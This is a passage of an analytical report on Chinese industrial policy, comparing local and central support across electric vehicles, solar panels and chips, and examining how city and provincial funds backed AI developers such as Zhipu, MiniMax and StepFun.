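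The claim that centralisation did more harm than good rests on a rough comparison of these two effects. Luo and colleagues estimated that 2,562 of the industrial policies that came from Beijing would have been local if the balance of 2012 had lasted, and that each lost 0.274 points of fit. Centralisation also meant that officials no longer gained much from inventing policies, so they had less reason to avoid their rivals' ideas. This improved the fit of 9,376 local policies by about 0.02 points each. The researchers put the annual cost at 580 billion yuan of industrial output and the benefit at 121 billion.

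The calculation is shaky. The inputs listed for the cost multiply to about 440 billion yuan, not 580 billion, which would reduce the ratio of cost to benefit from nearly five to about 3.6. In a 2026 summary, Luo and colleagues put the lost output at 400 billion yuan and the loss of patents at around 750 a year, whereas the original paper gave a gross loss of more than 10,000. The ratio is more reliable than the sums of money, because the uncertain effect of fit on output appears in both the cost and the benefit and cancels out. Centralisation probably made industrial policies less suitable on balance, but the calculation covers only fit, so it doesn't show whether centralisation did more harm than good overall.

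### What happens to cities that copy a pioneer

Fang and colleagues ranked about 330 cities by when they first supported each industry and asked whether the results differed between early and late adopters. The table shows the approximate change associated with a policy in the first city, a city in the middle and the last one, based on their estimates and their assumption that the effect changes at a constant rate along the ranking.

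| Outcome | First city | 165th city | Last city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of new firms | +7% | +6% | +5% |
| Total capital of new firms | +15% | +8% | +2% |
| Average capital per new firm | +9% | +1% | −6% |
| Revenue of a given firm | +1% | −5% | −10% |
| Profit of a given firm | +2% | −2% | −6% |

Late adopters attracted almost as many new firms as pioneers, but the firms were smaller. Existing firms did worse when their city joined late, and the estimated effect on a firm's revenue turned negative after roughly the 27th city joined.

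One explanation is that the industry already had too many firms. Another is that late adopters made worse choices. They paid less attention to industries where they were already strong and relied more on subsidies and cheap land, which are easy to hand out. They made less use of research support and of policies to bring related firms together. Their mix of measures was also closer to that of the province or the central government, which suggests they adapted it less to local needs.

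Fang and colleagues describe their findings as "only descriptive", and factors other than imitation could explain them. The pioneers may have chosen an industry because its local prospects were improving, and an industry may be less profitable by the time the last cities enter it, whatever their policies. The results are therefore stronger evidence that late entrants do badly than that imitation is the cause. That distinction may not matter much to a city considering a crowded industry.

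Across all cities, government support reached firms in favoured industries, which received about 6 per cent more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term loans. More firms also entered these industries, but the increase began a year before the policy. Either investors knew the policy was coming, or officials chose industries that were already growing.

The effect on productivity was positive but short-lived, and it varied considerably between types of support. Research support had the strongest positive association with productivity, and help with investment and credit also had a positive one. Measures to encourage new businesses had a negative association, perhaps because they drew in weaker firms. State-sponsored industrial funds, which cities now use to attract AI companies, had no clear association. The positive results may be overstated because the researchers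 calculated productivity from revenue, which a subsidy can increase without making a firm more efficient.

### Why a province and the country want different things

Provincial officials with excellent information and no interest in promotion could still choose policies that serve the country poorly. Chen, Liu and Song explained why in *Decentralized Industrial Policy*, using a model of trade between provinces.

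Their argument begins with upstream industries, which make inputs for other industries. If difficulty getting credit adds 10 per cent to the cost of every purchase between firms, a material that changes hands three times before reaching the consumer costs 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33 times what it should. Firms therefore use too little of it. A subsidy for an upstream industry can correct much of this, but the benefits go to the industry's customers, many of whom are in other provinces.

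A province can often gain more from import substitution, which means making for itself what it used to buy from elsewhere. For the same money, for example, it might gain more from a factory that assembles machines it now buys from a neighbour than from a maker of components that firms across the country use.

| | Assembly factory | Component maker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the subsidy | −10 | −10 |
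| Gain inside the province | +16 | +8 |
| Effect on other provinces | −9 | +16 |
| **Net result for the province** | **+6** | **−2** |
| **Net result for the country** | **−3** | **+14** |

The provincial government will choose the factory, although the country would be better off with the component maker. If the neighbouring province reasons the same way, it will build a factory to replace something it buys from the first province. Both provinces will then have funded factories instead of component makers.

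Chen and colleagues used 2012 trade data to estimate how much a subsidy to each industry in each province would benefit the province and how much it would benefit the country. The correlation between the two was only 0.24. Subsidies to industries that sold more of their output as inputs to other provinces tended to benefit the country more but the province less.

Provinces seem to have put their own benefit ahead of the national benefit when they could. Companies owned by local governments held a larger share of an industry's capital where the provincial benefit was high, while the national benefit made no clear difference. The pattern was strongest in the richer eastern provinces, which depend less on money from Beijing. But development zones approved by provincial governments tended to prioritize industries with a higher national benefit. Beijing can easily check a zone's stated priorities,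 but it has more trouble supervising how a province runs its own companies.

In the model, the subsidies that went through local state companies were worth about 2.9 per cent of GDP and raised national welfare by 0.2 percentage points. The gain would have been about twice as large if the money had gone where it most benefited the country, rather than where local governments chose to spend it.

These results seem to contradict those of Luo and colleagues, who found that policies from Beijing worked less well than local ones, but the two studies measured different things. Luo and colleagues measured the growth of an industry in the city that promoted it, so a factory's growth counted in full even if it took its sales from a neighbouring province. Chen and colleagues counted the neighbour's loss, but they compared provinces with an ideal planner who knows the national benefit of every subsidy.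 The studies could both be right if cities know best which industries will grow locally but ignore the harm to other places, while ministries care about the whole country but lack the knowledge to do better.

### How rivals avoid copying each other and still grow alike

Fang and colleagues found that cities in the same province increasingly supported the same industries. Cities whose choices were more similar to their neighbours' also did more of their trade within their own borders. This could reflect local protectionism, though a city that makes the same things as its neighbours also has less reason to buy from them. The growing similarity is surprising if officials avoid copying their rivals.

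The two studies' findings differ partly because they made different comparisons. Fang and colleagues looked at the industries that cities in one province chose over time. Luo and colleagues looked at policies of every kind in pairs of cities across the country, and tested whether a pair became less alike when its leaders were closer rivals. All cities can become more alike over the years while close rivals remain slightly less alike than they would be without the rivalry. The effect of rivalry was small and weakened after 2013.

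The more important reason is that cities can become alike without learning from one another. The central and provincial governments tell all of them which industries matter, and a mayor who follows that advice gives no credit to a rival. Rivalry may even encourage mayors to follow it, since cities kept closer to the central government's choice of industries in provinces with more cities, where a mayor has more competitors for promotion. Officials have less reason to adopt a rival's method, because the rival can then claim to have invented it. For example, Shanghai and Beijing both decided to limit licence plates, but Beijing would not use Shanghai's auction.

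Local governments in China can thus copy each other's goals too much and each other's methods too little. For AI, that would mean many cities build data centres but few learn from the city that runs one well.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Neither large study provides much direct evidence about frontier models. Luo and colleagues tracked policies from 2020 or earlier, and Fang and colleagues examined documents only up to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The outcomes they measured were output, exports, patents, new firms, revenue and productivity. A country could improve on all of these by using AI widely in its factories and still have no model near the frontier.

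The studies also measured average effects, whereas frontier capability depends on the best few developers. If a hundred cities support start-ups and 99 of the efforts fail, the average result will be poor, but the country may have gained a leading developer. The studies could therefore understate the value of local experiments. They could also understate the harm, since weak AI firms may use chips that the best developers need.

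The findings on fit apply only in part. Luo and colleagues note that data centres cost more to run without a cool climate and reliable electricity, so location clearly matters. But their measure relies on ten years of investment, which is a poor guide to an industry that barely existed ten years ago. It also leaves out size, so a cluster could suit its location and still be too small to be efficient.

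Luo and colleagues found no evidence that China's central policies favoured industries with larger economies of scale, which weakens the case for central control of AI. Central policies were somewhat more likely than local ones to support industries on a US government list of critical supply chains. That difference disappeared when the researchers compared the central policies with an equal number of local ones, chosen to include those most focused on the listed industries. Beijing could act differently with AI, but its past industrial policy gives little reason to assume that it would pool resources well.

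The results on late adopters probably carry over better, at least to the many cities that want an AI industry but have no leading university or developer. Those cities can expect subsidies to attract new companies, but mostly small ones. Good methods can still spread, as compute vouchers have. But a method takes more than five years on average to reach half of its adopters, so it may arrive too late to help with the models it was designed for.

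Import substitution also applies to computing power. A province that rents it from Guizhou supports jobs and tax revenue there, so its government has a reason to build a data centre at home even if Guizhou's electricity is cheaper. Software that makes domestic chips easier to use is more like the component maker in the example. It would help developers throughout China, but the province that paid for it would get little of the benefit, so local governments are likely to spend too little on it.

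## What electric vehicles, solar panels and chips show about rivalry and consolidation

Supporters and critics of China's local rivalry describe much the same sequence: many cities back new firms, the firms build more capacity than customers need, prices collapse, the weaker firms leave and a few strong ones survive. Supporters usually cite electric vehicles and solar panels, while critics cite surplus car plants and a chip factory that never began production. Whether the process is worthwhile depends on the resources that the failed firms consume.

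### How a price war removes firms

Suppose a car factory has fixed costs of 4 billion yuan a year and spends another 100,000 yuan on each car. If it makes 200,000 cars a year, each one costs 120,000 yuan in total. If it makes only 50,000, each costs 180,000. When the industry has too many factories, an owner loses less by selling a car for 110,000 yuan than by leaving the factory idle, because the sale contributes 10,000 yuan towards fixed costs that the owner must pay anyway. Every owner has the same incentive, so the price falls towards 100,000 yuan and nobody covers their fixed costs.

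Firms leave the market when they run out of money, and without outside help, those with the highest costs tend to run out first. With generous support from its city, however, an inefficient firm may outlast an efficient one that has none.

A shakeout can be slow even without such support. Airlines have similar costs, since a half-empty plane costs almost as much to fly as a full one. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, they filed for bankruptcy 162 times, and the last big merger came 35 years later, according to the Chinese technology news site 36Kr (2026).

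### Electric vehicles: fast entry, slow exit

Between 2015 and the middle of 2017, China had more than 200 projects planned or under construction to build electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles. China Daily (2021) put their projected investment at 1.03 trillion yuan and their planned capacity at 21.24 million vehicles, more than fifteen times the 1.37 million such vehicles sold in China in 2020. Local governments became more cautious after 2019, when a project in Jiangsu province involving the American carmaker Saleen turned out to be bogus.

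Most of China's early electric vehicle start-ups disappeared quickly. The country had more than 500 in 2018 and fewer than 130 brands by 2025, according to Carsales' *China's EV bloodbath* (2025), though the comparison is rough because one company can own several brands. The number of car brands has hardly changed since 2023. Euromonitor's *The Illusion of Stability* puts it at 132 in both 2023 and 2024 and 129 in 2025, the first annual fall.

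The consultancy AlixPartners expects only 15 of 129 electric and plug-in hybrid brands to be financially viable by 2030, according to The Standard's *Only 15 electric vehicle brands in China will survive by 2030*. Those 15 would average sales of 1.02 million vehicles a year and together hold about three-quarters of the market. The other 114, if they all survived, would sell about 45,000 each. AlixPartners also expects consolidation to be slower in China than elsewhere, because local governments may keep supporting unviable brands to protect jobs and suppliers.

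These figures suggest that companies can leave the market easily before they open a factory, but not afterwards. A start-up with only a business plan can close with little embarrassment to anyone, but closing a plant puts a city's residents out of work.

By October 2026 the car industry's profit margin had fallen to 3.6 per cent, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). Chinese officials call this kind of competition involution, meaning that it destroys returns without adding value, and Beijing is campaigning against it. A few deals have followed. The state-owned carmaker FAW bought a stake in Leapmotor, a younger electric vehicle company. *China's Auto Industry Is Entering an Era of "Slow Consolidation, Deep Restructuring"* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Changan began to merge the back offices of its Avatr and Deepal brands but kept both. Neither deal necessarily closes a factory.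 The shakeout is still at an early stage, more than a decade after the wave of entry began.

The industry nevertheless produced world leaders, including the carmaker BYD and the battery maker CATL. National policy explains much of this success. ITIF (2024), an American think tank, estimated that subsidies to the sector exceeded $230 billion between 2009 and 2023, mainly as rebates for buyers and exemptions from sales tax. Rebates help whichever firms attract customers, rather than the firms a city has chosen to invest in. The total is therefore a poor guide to what cities spent on land, factories and shares.

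Beijing also tied the subsidies to domestic content, which helped BYD and CATL to grow quickly and learn from experience. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimated a learning rate of 9.2 per cent for electric vehicle batteries, meaning that each doubling of a producer's cumulative output reduces its costs by 9.2 per cent, apart from any savings due to larger factories or general technical progress. If eight firms split the output equally and each learned only from its own production, each would be three doublings behind a single firm that produced the same total, and its costs would be 34 per cent higher (1 ÷ 0.908³ = 1.34).

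### Hefei's investment in NIO

NIO, which makes premium electric cars, was close to bankruptcy in early 2020. According to Bloomberg, the venture capital funds and foreign investors who had financed its rise no longer wanted to fund it. Hefei, the capital of Anhui province and site of NIO's main manufacturing base, pledged 5 billion yuan for 17 per cent of the core business.

Provincial and central state investors joined the city, which brought the total to 7 billion yuan for 24.1 per cent. NIO (2020) published the terms. NIO would transfer its main Chinese operations to a new company, NIO China, and add 4.26 billion yuan in cash. The parties valued the operations at 17.77 billion yuan, based on 85 per cent of NIO's recent average market value, so the investors' share was:

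7 ÷ (7 + 4.26 + 17.77) = 24.1%

The investors were to pay half the money at the start and the rest in four instalments by March 2021. In return, NIO China would have its headquarters in Hefei.

NIO's share price then rose sharply, and the company bought back part of the state investors' stake. It paid 7.5 billion yuan for shares that had cost them 1.5 billion, according to a company representative in China Services Info's *Anhui leverages new philosophy to succeed*. The investors recovered more than the 7 billion yuan they had agreed to put in, and they still owned part of the company. The Japan Times (2022) put Hefei's return at up to 5.5 times its investment. That figure and the fivefold return on the buyback apply only to the shares the investors sold.

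NIO later needed more money, and in September 2024 it announced another 3.3 billion yuan from state investors (NIO, 2024). TechNode's *China's NIO receives investment from local government funds* (2025) reports that two funds controlled by Hefei and Anhui had paid in 2.8 billion yuan of this by the end of February 2025. NIO delivered 326,028 vehicles in 2025, and its deliveries in the second quarter of 2026 were 49.4 per cent higher than a year earlier. But it still sells far fewer than the 1.02 million vehicles that AlixPartners expects viable brands to average.

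The case fits poorly with the theory of soft budgets, because a local government rescued a failing firm and the firm recovered. However, Hefei behaved much like a private investor, buying shares at a discount and selling many of them when the price was high. The case is also weak evidence of how well cities choose firms, because Hefei is famous for having chosen well.

Hefei's money had less effect on where NIO does its research. Some executives moved to the city, but NIO's *Form 20-F* for 2025 lists the research centre for production models in Shanghai, the software centre in Beijing and the centre for autonomous driving in San Jose, California. Only the manufacturing centre is in Anhui.

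### What solar subsidies achieved

The evidence on solar panels is better, because economists have studied the subsidising cities as a group. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,718 Chinese panel manufacturers that operated at some point between 2004 and 2021. By 2020, 43 of the country's 358 cities had subsidised the industry. Nineteen of them supported production, and ten of those also supported innovation. Thirty cities subsidised panel installation.

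The researchers compared each subsidising city with a weighted combination of cities that never subsidised solar but whose industries had previously grown in the same way. Subsidies increased patents by about 64 per cent, from 13.1 to 21.5 a year in an average city. They also increased revenue, exports and the number of firms. The effects on patents and the number of firms lasted at least 13 years. Subsidies for installing panels did little to help local manufacturers, so support for production and innovation accounted for most of the growth.

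A city's gain could still have been another city's loss, as in the example of the two assembly factories. To check, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues built a model in which firms could both take business from firms in other cities and learn from them. In the model, the benefits of learning outweighed the lost business, and local subsidies explain 45 per cent of the growth in solar innovation between 2006 and 2020, 38 per cent of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy produced $1.65 of benefits in China, not counting those from lower carbon emissions.

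That last figure is probably too generous. It counts the industry's additional revenue as a benefit, on the grounds that most of it paid for Chinese labour and materials. But other industries could have used many of the same workers and materials. The data also end in 2020, so they exclude any losses from price wars since then.

In the model, the type of subsidy mattered much more than which cities offered it. If Beijing had spent the same amount on identical subsidies in every city from 2007, consumers would have gained about 12 per cent, almost exactly as much as they did from the local policies. If it had put most of the money into innovation, they would have gained 52 per cent, because every manufacturer could have learned from the results.

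This comparison assumes that Beijing would have supported solar manufacturing as early as the cities did, which is doubtful. The industry first grew by exporting, with help from local governments. Beijing created a domestic market to save it only after the financial crisis, when European governments cut their installation subsidies, according to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*. For *Exploiting the Implementation Gap*, Nahm interviewed executives at 43 wind and solar firms and concluded that local support for manufacturing had corrected a weakness in Beijing's policy, which paid too little attention to production skills. Solar is therefore a good example of local governments finding an opportunity that the centre had undervalued.

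Some local champions still failed. Suntech, which had worked closely with the city of Wuxi, became insolvent in 2013. Another solar company bought its main manufacturing business, so the factories and much of the knowledge stayed in the industry.

### What Wuhan lost on Hongxin

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, founded in late 2017, planned to spend 128 billion yuan to make some of China's most advanced chips. Beijing's national chip fund had raised only slightly more, about 139 billion yuan, in its first round for the whole industry. Wuhan's Dongxihu district provided 200 million yuan to start the company, and the founders promised 1.8 billion, according to WAMC, an American public radio station. The city wanted a well-known company for its new cybersecurity park and twice named Hongxin its most important construction project.

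The founders did not provide the money they had promised, and most of the remaining funding did not arrive either. Caixin's *Wuhan Gives Up on Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project* (2021) reported that the project was still short of 112.3 billion yuan by July 2020. In February 2021 Hongxin told its workers to resign. The project had by then consumed more than 15 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Wuhan's Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project Isn't as Special* (2020). That is a large loss, more than twice what the state investors put into NIO in 2020, but only about an eighth of the planned budget that made Hongxin famous.

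For more than three years, Hongxin also tied up people and equipment that China could not easily replace and that a competent firm could have used. Evertiq reported that it hired many engineers and managers from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. It also bought an advanced lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML, and mortgaged it for 581.8 million yuan. Boyd writes in *Billion Dollar Heist* that other Chinese chipmakers were struggling to buy ASML equipment even when they had the money, because the United States was pressing the Dutch government to block sales.

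Some locally backed chipmakers have done better. Hefei also supported ChangXin, which bought a licence to foreign patents and announced mass production of memory chips in September 2019, according to CnTechPost's *Meet the biggest winner behind NIO's surge* (2020). ChangXin has since become one of the country's main chipmakers. Yangtze Memory, another leading producer, developed in Wuhan itself with money from both the province and the national chip fund. Hongxin's failure shows how much a badly chosen project can waste when equipment and experience are scarce, but it does not prove that local governments cannot build a chip industry.

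Central coordination has worked better for at least one narrow goal. Potkin reported in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in early 2025. Manufacturers need this type of machine to make the most advanced chips. ASML had already proved that such a machine was possible, so China had less need for many teams trying different ideas.

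### Which precedent fits frontier training

Four features explain much of why failed entrants did less harm in solar panels and cars than in chips. The table compares these industries with the training of frontier models.

| Feature | Solar panels | Electric vehicles | Advanced chips | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest efficient scale | Small enough for hundreds of firms to enter | Large, probably hundreds of thousands of cars a year | Very large, with factories costing billions of dollars | From about a thousand top chips to more than 100,000, and rising |
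| Movement of knowledge | Firms learn from one another, even between cities | Partial, since producers also need their own experience | Slow, because few engineers have the experience | Fast for published methods, slower for experience of large runs |
| Supply of inputs | Producers can generally buy what they need | Producers can generally buy what they need | Export controls restrict the best equipment | Export controls restrict the best chips |
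| Reuse of losers' assets | Other firms can take over factories | Other firms can take over plants, but cities resist closures | Machines have other uses, but an unfinished factory has few | Other developers can use the chips, but their value falls quickly |

Scale alone would not rule out many entrants in AI. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the 21,000 H100s needed for a GPT-5-scale run would cost about $630 million, or one-thirtieth of Hongxin's planned budget. A developer can also rent a cluster for a few months, whereas a chipmaker has to build a factory. Several Chinese cities could afford a cluster of this size if they could get the chips.

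Knowledge spreads among AI developers at least as easily as it did among solar firms. A developer can read a competitor's technical paper, download an open-weight model or hire someone who worked on it. When one firm finds a way to train with half the computation, others can often adopt it within months. The solar results suggest that paying for shared discoveries does more good than paying for production. This is a reason to prefer Hangzhou's payments for open-source models to subsidies for another data centre.

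The supply of inputs is the most important difference between AI and the successful precedents. A weak solar firm did not stop a strong one from making panels, because suppliers could expand. The weak firm's orders may even have helped the strong one by paying for some of that expansion. A weak AI project can keep imported chips from stronger ones, as Hongxin did with its lithography machine and its engineers from TSMC.

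AI chips are easier to reuse than a half-built factory, if their owner is willing to sell or rent them. A data centre also employs far fewer people than a car plant, so officials have less reason to keep it open to protect jobs. But someone has to move or connect chips that are spread across many cities, and the chips would lose much of their value during a shakeout as slow as the one in electric vehicles.

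On balance, frontier training resembles advanced chipmaking more than solar panels or cars, because the losers use up inputs that the winners need. There is still a good case that it is closer to solar panels and cars. DeepSeek's success with relatively little computation suggests that finding better methods can matter as much as owning more chips, and many teams are more likely than one to find them. Hongxin is also an extreme comparison, because its founders never produced the money they had promised, while many cities that support AI cover a small part of established developers' costs.

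These arguments support competition between research teams more than competition between cities to own clusters. Several teams can test ideas on small numbers of chips, and the best can then train at full scale. Beijing already uses a similar method for some research projects, in which several groups work on the same task and the government selects one or two winners. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) calls this "horse racing". It reduces the risk of backing the wrong group, but at frontier scale China can have only as many competing groups as it has large clusters.

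A different industry could become the better precedent for AI if domestic chips replace imported ones and Chinese factories can expand to meet demand. Orders from cities would then help pay for new production lines, and an idle computing cluster would waste mostly money, as surplus solar factories did.

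## How local backing affects model developers and where researchers work

Most of China's leading AI developers had private funding and working models before any city invested in them, unlike NIO, which Hefei rescued after private investors had lost interest. Local government money still mattered to some of these developers, above all to Zhipu in the year before it listed on the stock exchange.

### Who paid for the first models

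| Developer | Home city | Main private funders | First known local government investment | What it had released by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | None before 2026 | V3 and R1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen team | Hangzhou | Alibaba itself | None | Not applicable |
| Moonshot | Beijing | HongShan, Alibaba | None in its early rounds | Not applicable |
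| Zhipu | Beijing | Legend Capital, Meituan, Ant, Tencent | November 2024 | GLM-130B, ChatGLM and GLM-4 |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | miHoYo, IDG, HongShan, Alibaba | November 2023 | Several language models and a chat app |
| StepFun | Shanghai | Tencent, Qiming, 5Y Capital | By December 2024 | Step-2, with a trillion parameters |

DeepSeek is the best evidence against a large role for local government. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it with profits from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the American export controls. DeepSeek raised no outside money until its financing rounds of 2026. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the problem was the shortage of advanced chips and had never been money. No official chose DeepSeek, and few would have, because a city that wants jobs and tax revenue has little reason to back a hedge fund with no plan for a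 product.

Hangzhou already had a good university and a large pool of engineers, many of whom had worked at Alibaba, before it began competing over AI. Rivalry is easier to see in the reaction to DeepSeek. In February 2025, official media in neighbouring Jiangsu province asked why the company had come from Hangzhou and not from Nanjing.

Alibaba, Hangzhou's largest company, needed a city's help even less. In early 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure, almost a hundred times what all local governments put into Zhipu. It also helped finance competitors in Beijing and Shanghai without asking them to move. In 2024 it paid about $800 million for roughly 36 per cent of Moonshot, and it owned 13.7 per cent of MiniMax shortly before that company listed. Ant, its financial affiliate, held 4 per cent of Zhipu.

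### How eight local governments came to own part of Zhipu

Zhipu's funding history is unusually well documented because companies that list in Hong Kong must disclose who invested in them, when and at what price. Academics from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019. Before its November 2024 funding round, it had raised 2.6 billion yuan, nearly all from venture funds and technology companies. Funds that local governments control or mainly finance then invested 3.9 billion yuan in about six months.

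| Local government | Investment (million yuan) | Round completed |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing city | 400 | November 2024 and May 2025 |
| Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | December 2024 |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | December 2024 |
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | December 2024 |
| Zhuhai city | 500 | May 2025 |
| Hangzhou city and its Shangcheng district | 450 | May 2025 |
| Chengdu High-Tech Zone | 300 | May 2025 |
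| Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | May 2025 |

The table leaves out smaller amounts of public money that reached Zhipu through privately managed funds. For example, a company owned by the city of Kunshan provided 30 per cent of one fund run by Qiming, a venture capital firm that invested early in Zhipu. Qiming chose the investment, and Kunshan shared in the profit.

The local governments invested late, and in the last round they paid about nine times the price that investors had paid in April 2021. Even so, Zhipu went public in January 2026 at a price roughly 75 per cent above theirs, and its shares rose more than tenfold at one point, according to Lee, in *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*. Existing shareholders cannot sell until January 2027, so the gains are still on paper.

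Zhipu would probably have struggled without local government money. By the end of 2025 it had spent about 4.9 billion of the 8.4 billion yuan it had raised from investors. Without that money it would have raised only 4.5 billion, and would have had to spend less, borrow more or find other investors. Finding other investors became harder after January 2025, when the United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist. Rivalry between local governments probably allowed Zhipu to keep training large models until it could sell shares to the public, though it did not create the company.

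In return, the investors got the right to require Zhipu to buy back their shares in some circumstances. They gave up this right when Zhipu applied to list, but would have regained it if the listing had failed. A buyback clause makes an investment more burdensome for the company than a grant, although the clause is worth little to the investors if the company has run out of money.

Some funds apparently wanted local activity too. In October 2024, Zhipu founded a Tianjin subsidiary with a registered capital of 950 million yuan, the amount that the Tianjin fund invested shortly afterwards. A Beijing subsidiary founded the month before has a registered capital of 300 million yuan, the amount that Daxing district's fund invested. The matching sums suggest that both funds required Zhipu to commit the money to a local company. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Hangzhou, Chengdu, Zhuhai and Shanghai.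 Chengdu's fund hoped to produce Sichuan province's first major AI model, according to Global Neighbours' *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds*.

These conditions could scatter Zhipu's research team if the company had to put researchers in every city that invested. But registered capital does not show where people work, and a subsidiary may do little more than sell to local customers. An office in Chengdu also does not need a computing cluster there, because Zhipu relies heavily on other companies' computing power and can rent it wherever a large enough cluster exists.

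Investing in a well-known developer also brings publicity. DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO* counted five deals worth 3 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2025, all with investors linked to local governments. The corresponding investments in the table total just under 2 billion yuan. For example, Pudong's deal was announced as 1 billion yuan, but its fund had paid only half when Zhipu listed. The rest may have been due later or in another form.

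After Zhipu's listing, the Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) called it a milestone that put the city at the forefront of the global race in large models. A district of Nantong, a city near Shanghai, also had a stake in Zhipu through its two-year-old fund of funds, and the Nantong government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026) presented the listing as the fund's first success. If officials gain credit merely for owning part of a successful company, they have good reason to invest in companies that already look likely to succeed.

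### Shanghai's investments in MiniMax and StepFun

MiniMax relied less on local government. Its first investors included miHoYo, the Shanghai company behind the video game *Genshin Impact*, which still held 6.4 per cent of MiniMax after it listed in Hong Kong, according to TechNode's *MiHoYo-backed AI firm MiniMax jumps on Hong Kong debut* (2026). MiniMax had trained four language models by October 2022 and had agreed funding rounds worth $388 million by summer 2023. A Shanghai state fund first invested in November 2023, and two others led the last two rounds before the listing, according to Longport's *Behind this wave of AI companies going public*.

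The lead investor in a funding round did not necessarily supply most of the money. Before MiniMax listed, no shareholder outside a group of technology companies and private investors held more than 1.9 per cent of the company. A stake of that size was worth about $80 million at its last private valuation, while the final private round raised $390 million. Several Shanghai funds together may have contributed more than $80 million, but MiniMax hardly needed the money. It had spent only about $470 million, or 30 per cent, of the $1.56 billion it had raised, and earlier rounds had brought in more than twice what it spent.

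StepFun is a better example of a developer that depends on local support, although it has not published comparable accounts. It began in Shanghai in 2023, and Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment helped fund its December 2024 round. The models StepFun had released that July gave the round's investors confidence, an investment manager told KrASIA (*As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise*). In January 2026 the company raised another 5 billion yuan, more than either Zhipu or MiniMax had just raised by listing, according to Caixin Global's *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals* (2026). KrASIA's *China's investors double down on AI frontrunners* lists funds from Shanghai's Pudong and Xuhui districts and state investors from Wuxi and Xiamen among the new investors.

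Local money may become less important, at least to developers that can sell shares. Zhipu plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, nearly four times what local governments invested in it. MiniMax is also preparing a mainland listing, and both companies want the money for computing power and training, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

For a few years, local investors kept more developers competing than private money might have supported. Zhipu has published the parameters of many of its models, so other developers can build on its work. Zhipu and StepFun had both trained large models before the cities invested, so the chips they rented were at least used by experienced teams. Funding a new developer so that a province can have its own model would be much harder to justify.

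### Research on the state as venture capitalist

The six leading developers are an unusual group. Government funds have invested in thousands of other companies, and they spent $912 billion across all industries in a decade, according to City AM's *Why doesn’t the UK government run its own venture capital funds*. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared these funds with private ones by the Chinese AI firms they backed and how those firms developed afterwards.

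Private funds concentrated on the richer coastal regions, while government funds, many of them run by local governments, also invested in poorer ones. The firms that government funds chose had weaker records of producing software but grew faster after the investment. Private funds tended to invest after government funds did. Among AI firms with both kinds of investor, 71 per cent received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

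Beraja and colleagues suggest that government funds help private investors overcome a lack of information. A private investor in Shanghai knows little about a start-up in Guizhou, but the local government has met its founders and perhaps bought its software. When the government's fund invests, the private investor learns that someone with local knowledge thinks well of the firm. Private funds followed most readily when a firm with a weak record had backing from a fund in its home town, which fits this explanation.

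Private investors could also follow because partial city ownership may help a firm win the city's contracts, which they may value more than the government's opinion of the technology. Three of the four researchers had found in earlier work that Chinese facial recognition firms produced more commercial software after police contracts gave them access to large amounts of data. Private money would follow government money under either explanation, but only the one based on the government's opinion would mean that government funds are good at spotting talent.

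The 71 per cent figure also covers only firms that eventually attracted both kinds of investor, so it does not show how often government-backed firms go on to attract private money. Suppose government funds back 100 firms first and private investors later join 10 of them, while private investors back four other firms first and government funds join later. Government money would have come first in 10 of the 14 firms with both, or 71 per cent, even though 90 of the 100 firms that government funds backed first never attracted a private investor.

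Faster growth can also be misleading, because weak firms can grow faster than strong ones without catching up. A firm that goes from two software products to six grows by 200 per cent, while one that goes from 20 to 40 grows by 100 per cent but adds five times as many products. According to the Stanford summary, it is unclear whether the results justify the size of the investments.

Private investors backed Zhipu and MiniMax before government funds did, which is not the usual pattern. Government funds may well find neglected firms that make useful software for factories and hospitals, but in frontier AI they have mostly followed others' judgement. This was probably sensible, since an official in a poor region is not especially well placed to find people who can train large models.

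### Two cities produce most of the notable models

The China Academy of Urban Planning and Design's annual report identified 169 notable AI models released worldwide between January 2025 and September 2026, mainly in 11 cities or urban regions, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Cities Use Local Strengths to Play Leading Role*. American companies developed 94 of them and Chinese companies 60. Hangzhou had 27 and Beijing 24, so two cities with about 2.5 per cent of China's population accounted for 85 per cent of its notable models. All other Chinese cities, including Shanghai and Shenzhen, had nine in total.

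Competition between provinces and cities does not seem to have scattered frontier development across the country. Dozens of cities offer subsidies, but the most important companies have stayed in Hangzhou and Beijing, for reasons that predate the subsidies. Alibaba has been in Hangzhou since 1999, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied there, and the founders of Zhipu and Moonshot came from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

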